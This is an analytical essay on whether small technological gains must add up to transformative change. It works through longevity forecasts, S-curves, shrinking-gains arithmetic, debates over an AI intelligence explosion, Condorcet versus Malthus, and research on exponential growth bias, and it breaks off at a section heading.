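# Why people expect some technological progress but not transformative change, and whether the belief holds up

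## What does it mean to expect only limited technological progress?

Many people expect technology to keep improving but human life to stay much the same. They look forward to better medicines and faster computers but regard a life of 500 years as fantasy. On this bounded-progress view, technology will improve somewhat but level off before it transforms human life. Critics reply with the accumulation argument, that continuing small gains add up to large ones unless something stops them. Anyone who expects the small gains but not the large ones should then be able to say what will stop the progress.

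In a radio debate in January 2004, the bioethicist Leon Kass worried about a future in which people live indefinitely. The biologist David Sinclair thought the worry was unfounded, because medicine could lengthen life only modestly, by perhaps 30 percent. Kass replied that modest success in science often leads to advances far beyond what anyone expected. This account comes from *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004), and de Grey is not neutral, because he campaigns for research into reversing ageing. He adds that several prominent gerontologists expected drugs that imitate a low-calorie diet to lengthen life by about 20 percent, and called anything more inconceivable.

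De Grey sided with Kass, and his reasoning puts numbers on the accumulation argument. If a first treatment added 30 percent to healthy life, its patients would have about 20 extra years in which researchers could develop a second treatment, and then a third. At the ages when most people die, the yearly risk of death rises by about 10 percent with each year of age. If medicine cut the risk at every age by 10 percent a year, the two changes would roughly cancel out, and a person's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking.

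The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the 10 percent gain continues year after year, which Sinclair's side would deny. De Grey partly agreed with them. He accepted that later diet-imitating drugs would not do much better than the early ones, and put his hopes in repairing accumulated damage in cells and tissues instead. Both sides therefore expected one method to stop producing gains, but they disagreed about whether medicine as a whole would stop too.

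### Ceilings, plateaus and S-curves

Capability is what a technology, or a society's technology as a whole, can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A ceiling is a level of capability that progress never passes, and it can be just above today's level or far above it. Headroom is the factor by which capability could still rise before reaching the ceiling. If the ceiling is 100 times today's level, headroom is 100.

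A plateau is a period in which capability has stopped rising, for whatever reason, and it does not necessarily mean that capability has reached a ceiling. The air-speed record is an example. According to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, three or four generations of engine each improved and then gave way to a better one, until the record stuck at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. The last engine type had reached its limit, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. Whether this plateau is also a ceiling depends on whether somebody eventually pays for one.

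Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage each period, so the quantity doubles at regular intervals. At 2 percent a year, it doubles about every 35 years. An S-curve starts nearly exponential, then slows and flattens at a ceiling. Total cases in an epidemic usually follow an S-curve, multiplying while most people are still healthy and leveling off as fewer people are left to infect.

An S-curve that starts at 1 and at first nearly doubles each period is usually written as K × 2ᵗ / (K − 1 + 2ᵗ), where K is the ceiling and t is the number of periods. As K grows without limit, the formula approaches plain doubling. The table compares plain doubling with two S-curves, with ceilings of 1,000 and 100.

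| Periods elapsed | Exponential growth | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 98 |

This is an idealisation, because no single number captures a real technology's capability. But the same problem arises with real technologies. For the first four periods, the columns are so close that ordinary measurement error could hide the difference. Statisticians face this problem when they fit S-curves. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found that fits using only the early and middle part of an S-curve were consistent with an extremely wide range of ceilings.

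Both S-curves flatten, but one does so only after capability has risen about a thousandfold. Showing that growth follows an S-curve would therefore settle the matter in favour of the bounded-progress view only if headroom were small. People often say that growth in some field "must be an S-curve" as though that were enough by itself.

### Three trajectories

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts humanity's possible long-run futures into four families: extinction, endlessly repeated collapse and recovery, plateau, and "posthumanity". By posthumanity he means a condition so changed, for instance in life expectancy or population size, that it no longer counts as the human condition. Three trajectories in the plateau and posthumanity families are relevant here.

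Under stasis, technological capability stays close to where it is now. Bostrom thinks this is implausible because it would mean development happened to halt in our own time, just after the fastest change in recorded history. It would also break long trends. If the world economy kept growing at the pace of the half-century before he wrote, the world would be almost 50 times richer by 2100.

The bounded-progress view is that technological capability will rise well above today's level and then plateau permanently, below the point at which human life would change fundamentally. This view avoids the odd assumption that progress ends today, but Bostrom doubts it too, because he can find no plausible cause that would stop development at that particular level.

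Another possibility is growth that carries capability past the point of fundamental change. Bostrom draws this twice, as a sudden leap and as a slow climb. The slow version is easy to forget. Someone who rejects every prediction of imminent upheaval may still expect the slow climb if asked about the next few thousand years.

### Four ways to deny a large change

Someone who calls a 500-year life absurd might mean that it is impossible, that people will never achieve it, that it won't happen soon, or that it would make little difference if it did. People don't usually distinguish these claims in ordinary speech, but only the first two imply a permanent limit on what technology will achieve.

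Calling a transformative change impossible means claiming that nature rules it out. *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings*, a review of longevity research, reports one such claim, that even under ideal biological conditions, blood markers of ageing would become so abnormal between the ages of 120 and 150 that the body could not survive. If so, the limit would hold however fast medicine progressed. Blagosklonny (2021) argues against a fixed limit in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*. Leading demographers, he writes, put the natural limit at about 122 years, but in animals the diets, drugs and genetic changes that slow ageing also extend the maximum lifespan, and medicine has not yet used such treatments in humans. If he is right, the figure of 122 describes people who were not treated for ageing, so it is a poor guide to what treatment could do.

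Bostrom notes that a person who faced a 20-year-old's risk of death at every age would have a life expectancy of about a thousand years. Anyone who denies that very long lives are possible is therefore claiming that nothing could keep the risk near that level. This biological claim may be true, but the strangeness of a thousand-year lifespan is not evidence for it.

A technology can also be physically possible but never developed. Bostrom's "Technological Completion Conjecture" is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless research and development effectively cease. A sceptic can reject the conjecture because they think some technologies are too difficult to develop however long people try, or accept it and expect research and development to effectively cease. Either way, capability has a ceiling set by difficulty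 or human decisions rather than by the laws of physics.

Doubting that a transformative change will happen soon is different from doubting that it will ever happen. In the spring of 2013, for its report *Living to 120 and Beyond*, Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults what science would achieve by 2050. Sixty-nine percent expected a cure for most forms of cancer and 71 percent expected artificial limbs that outperform natural ones, but only 25 percent thought the average American would live to 120. These answers may partly reflect a belief that progress will be limited. But because the question asked only about 2050, a respondent who expects an average life of 120 in the year 2200 would have answered "no", as would one who thinks it will never happen.

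Professional sceptics often argue about dates too. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *How to Think about Progress* warns of a "horizon bias", the tendency to believe that if people can picture technology doing something, it must be close. The warning is sensible, but it doesn't bear on what technology can eventually do. Bostrom asks doubters whether they mean that a difficult technology will not arrive in 50 years, in 200, or in 10,000. Even de Grey, a bold forecaster, thought effective human therapies were at least 25 years away and possibly 100.

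The last claim is that life extension would not matter. Bostrom notes that a capability can exist and go unused, and 56 percent of Pew's respondents said they personally would not want treatment that let them live to at least 120. Others care more about the quality of their years than the number. McKeever (2026) reports in *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* that 64 percent of 1,000 American adults would accept a shorter life if it were free of physical and mental decline. But some people who dislike the prospect of much longer lives expect them to matter a great deal, because they fear they would bring overpopulation and economic strain.

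In practice the denials travel together. Among Pew's respondents who thought radical life extension would be good for society, 38 percent expected an average life of 120 by 2050; among those who thought it would be bad, Pew Research Center found only 16 percent. Logically the two questions have little to do with each other. The survey cannot show which opinion shapes the other, or whether something else shapes both. (People who had heard of the research beforehand were also more likely to expect it to succeed.)

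The accumulation argument therefore applies only to people who think a large change is impossible or will always be out of reach. Their view implies a limit on progress, so it is fair to ask what that limit consists of. Someone who says only "not in my lifetime" has to defend only an estimate of how fast progress will be.

### Expecting any progress is itself recent

For most of history, people did not hold the bounded-progress view that can now feel like common sense. In *Visions of the Future*, as Bostrom summarises it, the economist Robert Heilbroner argued that expectations have passed through three phases. Through prehistory and most of recorded history, people with very few exceptions expected the material conditions of life never to change. From about the start of the eighteenth century until the second half of the twentieth, people in the industrialising countries came to believe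 that science could master nature, and the future looked inviting. In the third phase, which began around the Second World War and overlaps with the second, they have seen the future as promising but also impersonal, disruptive and dangerous. The Publishers Weekly review of the book describes this last change more starkly, as a fall into pessimistic resignation after about 1950.

The early expectation was reasonable given the evidence people had. Technology advanced so slowly that people could have noticed the change only by comparing periods very far apart, and nobody had the archaeology or detailed records to do that. Anyone who did notice a rise could have taken it for the upswing of a cycle, since many cultures thought of history as circular.

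Heilbroner's scheme is probably too neat. *The Idea of Progress*, a bibliographical essay by Nisbet, traces belief in the advance of knowledge, including practical knowledge, back to the Greeks. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Heilbroner's thesis is about the material conditions of life, and a Greek could believe that the practical arts improve without expecting his descendants to live differently. If Heilbroner's outline is even roughly right, the bounded-progress view is at most about three centuries old. It combines the eighteenth century's confidence in improvement with a much older belief that the human condition is fixed.

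### How much of the dispute is about technology?

The largest current dispute of this kind is over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a range of tasks, would transform society. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that engineers cannot settle it. Fisher and Severini divide the participants into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", and then divide each camp by how much certainty its members claim.

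Strong transformationalists, of whom the inventor Ray Kurzweil is the main example, think the transformation is inevitable. Weak transformationalists, such as Bostrom, think it is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible. Weak skeptics also forecast the long run but expect progress to follow a different curve. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully forecast so far ahead; the economist Daron Acemoglu, for instance, limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years. The bounded-progress view belongs with the weak skeptics, since strong skeptics assert no ceiling, although the two positions are easy to confuse in public argument.

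Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions: whether intelligence without biology is possible and recognisable, how far ahead we can reasonably predict, and whether innovation will outpace the obstacles to it, keep up with them or fall behind. They hold that no answer to these questions can be scientifically proven.

The argument between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis supports them on the last question. Both accept that individual technologies follow S-curves. Kurzweil believes that each technology is replaced by one with a steeper curve, so overall progress stays exponential, while Modis believes that the whole record of progress is the middle of one large S-curve. Kurzweil says they disagree only about how long the flattening will take, and the early rows of the table above show why past data have not settled this.

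Forecasters have been wrong both when they expected growth to level off and when they expected it to keep accelerating. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected the share of users to settle at about 72 percent, but Fisher and Severini put the American figure at around 92 percent and still rising. A century earlier, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal output and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

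Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry the heavier burden of argument, in part because they must show that technology will continue to progress exponentially. That requirement seems right for anyone who says AGI will remake society within a few decades, but it is too strong for someone who only expects transformation at some point. Bostrom's slow climb doesn't require exponential progress, because capability that rose in a straight line would eventually pass any fixed level if nothing stopped it.

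## Is it inconsistent to expect small gains and deny large ones?

Written out as premises, the accumulation argument runs as follows:

1. Technology will go on improving.
2. People will keep the gains and build on them.
3. Enough of these gains, added together, amount to transformative change, meaning change in the basic conditions of human life on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.
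4. Nothing will stop the process before it gets that far.

The conclusion is that transformative change will come eventually. None of the premises includes a date, so slow progress is not an objection to the argument.

All four premises could be true and the conclusion false, because gains could continue forever without interruption and still never add up to "enough" in the sense of premise 3. Critics of the bounded-progress view usually assume that its holders must be rejecting premise 4, and they ask what the obstacle is. The question is fair, but it doesn't address this gap in the argument.

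Premise 2 also matters more than it seems to, because steady invention alone does not guarantee steady growth. Suppose capability stands at 100 and inventors add 10 every year, but 5 percent of existing capability disappears each year as skills die out and equipment decays. The net gain is 5 in the first year and 4.75 in the second. Capability never passes 200, because at that level the yearly loss would equal the 10 that inventors add. A loss of 5 percent a year is probably far too high for a society with printing and computers, and Bostrom observes that useful information has tended to accumulate from generation to generation, although some regions have stagnated or regressed for long periods.

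### "Any progress is enough"

Popular versions of the argument often include the claim that the rate of progress makes no difference. The neuroscientist Sam Harris (2016) gave one version in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a TEDSummit talk with more than six million views on TED's site. Harris asks his audience to imagine two doors. Behind the first, people permanently stop making better computers and software. He thinks only something like a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid impact could cause that, and that it would almost by definition be the worst event in human history. Behind the second, people keep improving their machines year after year until the machines are more intelligent than they are.

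Harris then tells anyone who doubts that superintelligent AI is coming to find a fault in one of three assumptions: that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, that people will continue to improve their machines, and that "we don't stand on a peak of intelligence, or anywhere near it, likely". Under the first assumption, he argues that the rate of progress doesn't matter because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone". He adds that neither Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) nor exponential progress of any kind has to continue.

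Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, made a similar claim about video games at the Code Conference in the same month. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk* reproduces the journalist Ezra Klein's account of it. Musk said that forty years earlier the most advanced game was Pong, which was two rectangles and a dot, and that now millions of people could play together in photorealistic 3D. He argued that, given "any rate of improvement at all", games would become indistinguishable from reality. This would be true even if progress slowed by a factor of a thousand, he said, because 10,000 years is a very short time on an evolutionary scale. He concluded that we are almost certainly living in a simulation. According to Snopes (2017), a fact-checking site, he gave only one alternative, that civilisation will cease to exist, and said, "Those are the two options." He repeated the claim on Joe Rogan's podcast in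 2018, and *We're Probably Living in a Simulation, Elon Musk Says* reports that he included the alternative in the same sentence, saying that either games become indistinguishable from reality or civilisation ends.

Musk's numbers do not support his conclusion, even if progress holds steady at a thousandth of its present pace. Ten thousand years at that rate would yield only as much progress as ten years at today's, and it took about four times that long to get from Pong to the games of 2016. He was speaking off the cuff, and allowing a million years instead of 10,000 would fix the arithmetic. More seriously, both men leave out a third possibility, in which civilisation survives and technology keeps improving, but by less and less.

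"Any rate of improvement at all" can mean that every future year's gain will exceed some fixed amount, however tiny. In that case capability will eventually pass any given level. If it starts at 100 and rises by at least 0.001 a year, it will reach 1,000 within 900,000 years. But the phrase can also mean only that each year's gain will be greater than zero, which implies nothing about how far capability will go. Harris's "we just need to keep going" has the same ambiguity.

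### How gains can continue forever and still have a ceiling

Suppose capability starts at 100 and the first improvement adds 10. Each later improvement adds 90 percent as much as the one before, so the gains are 10, 9, 8.1, 7.29 and so on. Every step is an improvement and the steps never end, but capability never passes 200.

If S is the sum of all the gains, then 90 percent of S is 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 and so on, which is S without its first term, 10. The remaining 10 percent of S is therefore 10, so S is 100. In general, the gains add up to the first gain divided by (1 − r), where r is the size of each gain as a fraction of the one before. If r is 99 percent, the gains add up to 1,000 and the ceiling is 1,100. If the gains stay constant, there is no ceiling.

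| Steps completed | Each gain 90% of the last | Each gain 99% of the last | Constant gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 5 | 141 | 149 | 150 |
| 10 | 165 | 196 | 200 |
| 20 | 188 | 282 | 300 |
| 50 | 199 | 495 | 600 |
| 100 | just under 200 | 734 | 1,100 |
| 500 | just under 200 | 1,093 | 5,100 |

After five steps the three totals are about 141, 149 and 150. They would be hard to tell apart with only a rough measure of capability, yet one process has already made nearly half of its lifetime gains and another will continue without limit. In the 90 percent case, the fifth gain is only 6.6, about a third smaller than the first, and a careful observer might notice the decline. In the 99 percent case, the fifth gain is 9.6, and hardly anybody would notice the decline.

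The gains here shrink from the start, unlike those on an S-curve, but the ceiling is just as hard to infer from the early record.

Harris's three assumptions can therefore all be true while his conclusion is false. Suppose machines stand at 100 on some scale of intelligence, humans at 300, and the most intelligent system that physics allows at 10,000. Suppose also that intelligence is information processing, people improve their machines forever, and humans are nowhere near the peak. If the first gain is 10 points and each later gain is 90 percent of the one before, the machines will never get past 200. Harris needs a fourth assumption, that the gains will not shrink too quickly. He may well be right about that, but he does not argue for it, and he implies that he does not need to when he says that the rate does not matter.

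This example supports the bounded-progress view less than it may appear to, because shrinking gains do not always have a ceiling. Suppose we start at 100 and the gains are 10, then a half of 10, a third of 10, a quarter of 10, and so on. The gains shrink towards zero, but their sum (the harmonic series) grows without limit, though extremely slowly. After ten steps the total is only 129, compared with 165 for the process that can never pass 200. The process without a ceiling stays behind for thousands of steps and does not pass 200 until step 12,367.

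For the bounded-progress view to hold, the ceiling must also lie below the point at which life would change fundamentally. If that point were a capability of 150, even the process with a ceiling of 200 would reach it, at its seventh step. If it were 250, that process would never reach it, but the process in which each gain is 99 percent of the last would do so at step 17, only two steps later than with constant gains.

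### Walsh on machine intelligence

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh applies the same mathematics to machines that redesign themselves. He defines the "technological singularity" as the point at which a machine is intelligent enough to redesign itself and its intelligence begins to grow exponentially, soon exceeding human intelligence by orders of magnitude. People who expect this generally suppose that each generation of machine will be better than the last by a roughly constant fraction. Walsh replies that a system might improve itself infinitely many times and its intelligence might still never pass a certain limit. If each generation improves by only half as much as the previous one, he writes, the system will "never get beyond doubling its overall intelligence".

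The doubling depends on the size of the first gain. When each gain is half of the last, all the gains together come to twice the first one. A system that starts at 100 and first gains 50 approaches 200, as Walsh says. If it first gains only 10, it approaches 120, and if it first gains 300, it approaches 700. Halving therefore guarantees a ceiling but doesn't determine how high it is, and a ceiling of seven times the starting level might be high enough to matter.

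Walsh's example shows that runaway growth does not follow from self-improvement alone. Bostrom had already conceded this in *The Future of Humanity*. He wrote that if the easiest improvements come first, later ones will take more intelligence to achieve, so an intelligence explosion requires intelligence to grow faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. Walsh's example holds whether or not gains really do shrink in this way, which is an empirical question. In early 2016, Walsh thought that most AI systems had shown diminishing returns, with plenty of easy progress at the start and great difficulty afterwards, but that judgement is weak evidence about AI now.

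Walsh expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, so he was not a believer in bounded progress. He denied only that runaway exponential growth in their intelligence would follow, and he thought AI would have a large impact on work and war even without a singularity. Yampolskiy (2017) notes this in *The Singularity May Be Near* before answering Walsh's six arguments one by one. Yampolskiy had made similar arguments himself a year earlier, but he leaned towards expecting a singularity after weighing them against the opposing evidence.

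Walsh and Harris disagree most directly about how far intelligence could exceed the human level. Walsh sees no reason to suppose that human intelligence is at or near the limit, but equally little reason to suppose that the limit is far above it. Harris thinks it overwhelmingly likely that the range of possible intelligence extends much further than we now conceive. He illustrates this with a line that has the mathematician John von Neumann near one end, the audience a little below him and a chicken further down. But this line shows only how much room there is below us, and it would look the same if von Neumann had been close to the maximum.

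Harris's better argument is about speed. Electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no cleverer than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT could do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work in a week. Walsh anticipates this argument with his "fast thinking dog", which is unlikely to play chess however fast it thinks. This reply works against anyone who expects speed to improve a limited mind, but it has less force against Harris, who starts with the equivalent of a team of capable researchers. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds that the prospect of emulating human brains on computers further weakens the dog argument, presumably for the same reason. The speed argument still depends on machines reaching human level, which the shrinking-gains example puts in doubt.

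### Condorcet's hope and Malthus's sheep

The dispute is more than two centuries old, and its first participants were in some respects more careful than their successors. The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet argued that "nature has fixed no limits to our hopes" in *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, the last chapter of a book published in 1795, after his death. He considered an early version of the worry about shrinking gains, that knowledge would become too extensive and complicated for human minds to take in any more. He answered that people continually organise facts under more general ones and find simpler methods, so that people of ordinary ability can do what once took the greatest effort. He observed that a young man leaving school in his day might know more mathematics than Newton had acquired through deep study.

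Condorcet also thought that better medicine, food and housing, together with an end to extreme poverty and extreme wealth, would keep lengthening the average life, though he did not expect people to become immortal. He called this increase "indefinite", by which he meant that the length of life might keep rising towards a limit it could never pass, or might in time exceed any figure that anyone could name. He said that nobody yet knew which was true. In the table above, the first possibility corresponds to the column in which each gain is 90 percent of the last, and the second to the column of constant gains. Condorcet therefore believed that life would lengthen forever and also allowed that there might be a ceiling, and the two are consistent.

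Condorcet was less restrained in his introduction to *Progress of the Human Mind*. In a 1955 English edition, he writes that human perfectibility has no limit except the duration of the globe, and that progress will never reverse unless there is a general cataclysm or some comparable change in nature. This is very close to Harris's two doors. Some of the extravagance comes from translation, however. Keith Michael Baker, who retranslated the chapter as Condorcet's *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* (2004), notes that "perfectibility" now suggests absolute perfection more strongly than the French word did in the eighteenth century. In most places he prefers terms such as "betterment".

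The English economist Thomas Robert Malthus devoted a chapter of *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) to refuting him. Malthus had heard that livestock breeders had a maxim that they could refine their animals as much as they liked, because some offspring would always have the desired qualities to a greater degree than their parents. The breeders of Leicestershire sheep wanted small heads and small legs. By their maxim, they could continue until the heads and legs had practically vanished. Malthus thought this was absurd and concluded that there must be a limit, even though nobody can say where it is. He asserted that even if the breeding went on forever, the sheep's heads and legs would never be as small as a rat's.

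Malthus made the same point about flowers. He thought it would be presumptuous to claim to have seen the finest carnation anyone could ever grow, but safe to say that no gardener would grow one the size of a large cabbage. He concluded that people must distinguish unlimited progress from progress whose limit is merely "undefined", meaning that we do not know where it lies. He thought Condorcet had mistakenly inferred that progress was unlimited because some improvement had occurred and nobody could say where it would stop.

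Malthus gave a clear early defence of the bounded-progress view. He accepted small gains, and even thought that selective breeding might improve human size, strength and perhaps longevity to some degree. But he denied that unlimited gains followed, and he was right about the logic, because someone can reasonably say that a process will never reach a certain level without knowing exactly where it will stop.

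Malthus was less fair to Condorcet, who had explicitly allowed for a limit of this kind. He summarized Condorcet's first meaning of "indefinite" as a constant approach to an *unlimited* extent without ever reaching it, which leaves out the possible ceiling. The 1796 English translation of Condorcet is almost as confusing at that point, and the ceiling becomes clear only a couple of sentences later.

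Malthus also concluded, unnecessarily, that the breeders' maxim must be false because it led to an absurdity, and that at some point no lamb would improve on its parents. But the maxim could be true in every generation. Suppose a sheep's head is 20 centimetres long, the first generation of breeding shortens it by 1 centimetre, and each later generation shortens it by 90 percent as much as the one before. Heads would keep getting smaller forever, but never shorter than 10 centimetres. The breeders' only mistake would be to infer that heads could get as small as you like because they always get smaller.

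The sheep and the carnation are persuasive because everyone already knows something about how animals and plants are built. Malthus admitted that we know only from experience of weak carnation stalks that a giant carnation would fall over, and that many other substances could support a head as large as a cabbage. This weakens the analogy with technology, because the limit he describes belongs to one material and one method, and engineers who reach such a limit can look for another. De Grey reasoned this way about ageing when he looked beyond drugs that imitate diet to repairing damage. Anyone who applies Malthus's reasoning to technology as a whole needs a reason to think that the alternatives will run out too.

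Malthus thought he had such a reason in the case of human lifespan, because the natural length of life had shown no lasting increase since records began. Without some prior sign of change, he argued, predicting one was no better than predicting that the moon would hit the earth tomorrow. He said he would change his mind only on clear proof that humanity was making decided progress towards a limitless lifespan. No record could meet that standard, because however much lives had lengthened, the gains would still be finite and a limit might still lie ahead. His test is therefore too strict with people who expect great change, which is the opposite of the accumulation argument's fault.

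### Bostrom's more careful version

Bostrom accepts that technology could level off permanently, so he does not claim that any progress at all is enough to bring transformative change. He asks how likely technology is to level off where the bounded-progress view requires, either at today's level or somewhat higher, and argues against each possibility separately.

Bostrom argues against stasis by pointing to the pace of recent change and to the long economic trends that a halt would break. He also lists foreseeable technologies, including more immersive virtual reality, better surveillance, drugs that reshape mood and personality, control over the biochemistry of ageing, cognitive enhancement, nanotechnology and machine intelligence. Some of these may disappoint, but practically all of them would have to fail for capability to plateau now.

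Rapid change is good evidence against stasis but weaker evidence against a nearby ceiling. On a symmetrical S-curve, the gain per period is largest when the quantity has reached half of its ceiling, so people living through the fastest change in history could be at the halfway point, with only one doubling left. Bostrom mentions that the historian Vaclav Smil considers the 1880s the most innovative decade ever, which might suggest that the halfway point is long past. Economic output doesn't fit that suggestion, because on a symmetrical S-curve it could at most double after the moment of fastest growth, and by Bostrom's figures world output grew by some 3,700 percent over the twentieth century.

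Bostrom asks what could make development level off above today's level but below fundamental change. He considers natural laws, technical difficulty and a decision to stop, and finds all three unlikely. Known physics seems to permit conditions of life far beyond the human one, and a decision to stop would have to hold everywhere and permanently. His argument about difficulty is the most relevant to whether small gains add up to large ones. If fundamental change requires many hard but feasible steps, the number of steps affects only how long it takes. Difficulty would prevent the change only if the path couldn't be broken into feasible steps, for instance because it required an enormously complex system that nobody could build by trial and error or test in parts. This would have to be true of every route, whether through biotechnology, nanotechnology or AI.

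The shrinking-gains example partly answers this. Every step in it is feasible, but if the ceiling is 200, no number of steps will reach 300. Bostrom's reasoning is sound if the destination is a finite number of feasible steps away, and someone who believes progress is bounded can deny that it is. But they then have to deny it for every route. It's easy to believe that one line of research will yield ever smaller gains, but harder to believe this of every possible line, including those nobody has thought of yet.

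Bostrom recognises that small quantities can add up to a limited total, and he applies this to probabilities. One of his scenarios is a civilisation that repeatedly collapses and recovers without escaping the cycle. If every cycle brings some chance of escape, either to a transformed condition or to extinction, then escape is certain in the long run unless that chance falls towards zero quickly enough. If the chance stays at 1 percent per century, the probability of remaining in the cycle is about 37 percent after 100 centuries and less than 1 in 20,000 after 1,000 centuries. If the chance starts at 1 percent but falls by a tenth every century, the civilisation has a probability of about 90 percent of never escaping.

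He thinks that plateaus, like repeated collapses, become less likely over longer periods, though he considers them somewhat more likely to last because a very stable political system might deliberately preserve the status quo. His conclusion is therefore about probability, and a permanent plateau near the present level remains possible. But someone who predicts one is predicting that technology will stay within a narrow band indefinitely, and should be able to explain what would keep it there.

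### What would make the belief inconsistent

It is consistent to expect small gains and deny large ones. A person can believe that improvement will eventually stop, that it will continue forever in steps that shrink fast enough to keep the total gain limited, or that losses will eventually offset gains. Each of these beliefs is compatible with many years of real progress. Critics who treat the combination as a logical error, as Harris and Musk come close to doing, rely on an unstated assumption about the size of future gains.

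But a consistent belief can still be unsupported. Someone who says that technology will never transform human life should explain what would limit it, which might be a law of nature, the rising cost of each advance or a human decision. It is harder to say whether someone can justifiably believe in a limit without knowing its cause. Malthus could justifiably be sure that breeding could change sheep only so far because he knew a lot about sheep, but nobody knows nearly as much about all possible technologies.

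People who conclude that transformation *will* come also need a reason. They have to show that gains will not shrink too fast, and they cannot show this from past growth alone. People who only think transformation might come, or who only doubt that it will, have much less to prove.

Expecting small gains and denying large ones is inconsistent if one also thinks the small gains will never shrink or stop. Suppose someone thinks life expectancy is now 80 and will rise by two years every decade forever, but will never reach 500. These beliefs conflict, because at that rate it would reach 500 in 2,100 years. If the person instead thinks that the gains will start at two years and that each decade's gain will be 95 percent of the previous one, the beliefs are consistent, because life expectancy would rise forever without passing 120. The person would still have to explain why the gains would shrink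 at that rate.

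## Why does limited progress seem the natural expectation?

Few people probably came to expect limited progress by working out how fast gains will shrink. Most who expect it seem to find it obvious, and some habits of judgement that psychologists have described might explain why. People underestimate compound growth. They also tend to extend a rising trend less steeply than the data warrant, and to predict less future change in their own lives than they remember from the past. Researchers have studied these habits mainly with number series, loans and sales charts, so using them to explain beliefs about technology requires a further inference.

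### Exponential growth bias

*Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) defines exponential growth bias as the tendency to treat exponential growth as linear when judging it by intuition. In the classic experiment, from 1975, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extend exponentially growing series without calculating. According to the legal scholars Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90 percent of participants estimated less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds estimated less than a tenth of it.

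*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* restates a simple formula that Wagenaar and Sagaria found for the errors. If a series multiplies by e^b each period, people continue it as though it multiplied by roughly e^(βb), where β is typically below 0.2. If a quantity doubles every period and β is 0.2, a person expects it to grow by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 15 percent, each period. After five periods the quantity has grown 32-fold, but the person expects it only to have doubled.

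The size of the error depends on how the series is presented. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, participants did much better with falling series than with rising ones, and about 25 percent of those given numbers instead of graphs performed according to the statistical norm. This might matter for technology, since the same progress can be described as rising computing power per dollar or as a falling price of computing power.

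Education doesn't remove the bias. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) tested highly educated people who knew about the bias. They still vastly underestimated how much difference a cut in the growth rate would make, although their errors were smaller when the questions used doubling times. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, Levy and Tasoff (2017) found that participants also overrated their ability to answer questions about exponential growth, even with a spreadsheet.

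Stango and Zinman looked for the bias in household finances, using American surveys from the 1970s and 1980s. Interviewers asked people what they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and then what interest rate that implied. For someone who expects to repay $1,200, the true annual rate is about 35 percent, not the tempting 20 percent, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. Stango and Zinman found that more biased households borrowed more and saved less, after allowing for many other household characteristics.

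A later paper, *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, studied a representative sample of Americans who had an incentive to answer accurately. It classified about one-third of them as fully biased, which suggests that most people take at least some account of compounding. People with more bias had accumulated fewer assets. A simple graphical aid did not change the bias.

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, presents the original experiment as a case of flawed research that scientists cited more and more during the COVID-19 pandemic. The problem with any experiment of this type is that the "correct" answer assumes the series will continue exponentially, so a participant who expects it to slow down is marked wrong. Schonger and Sele themselves note that most or all of the phenomena people model as exponential have limited room to grow, so an S-curve may fit them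 better in the long run.

People who expected less than exponential growth during the COVID-19 pandemic were not always wrong. German experts and politicians warned of exponential growth in infections, but *COVID-19, mathematics education, and the evaluation of expert knowledge* reports that a straight line fitted the daily onsets before the German lockdown far better than an exponential curve, accounting for about 96 percent of the variation compared with about 42 percent. This result covers one country over a short period, and *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a systematic review, cites research that found exponential spread early in the pandemic and nearly exponential spread in some Ebola outbreaks.

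Loans and savings provide better evidence that the bias is real, because they avoid this difficulty. A contract fixes the interest rate, and the borrower has no reason to expect compounding to fade.

It is less clear that the bias explains the bounded-progress view, because underestimating growth does not imply a ceiling on it. Suppose capability stands at 100 and grows by 3 percent a year. After a century it will be about 1,920. Someone who sees the growth as a straight line of 3 points a year expects only 400 by then, but still expects capability to reach 1,920 after about 600 years. Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula has the same consequence. A person who perceives doubling as 15 percent growth will expect the 32-fold rise after 25 periods instead of five.

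Exponential growth bias could therefore explain why people think a transformation is very far away. Explaining why they think it will never come requires another assumption, perhaps that people look only a lifetime or two ahead, expect little change in that time, and treat "not for centuries" as "never". That seems plausible, but none of these experiments tested it.

### Trend damping

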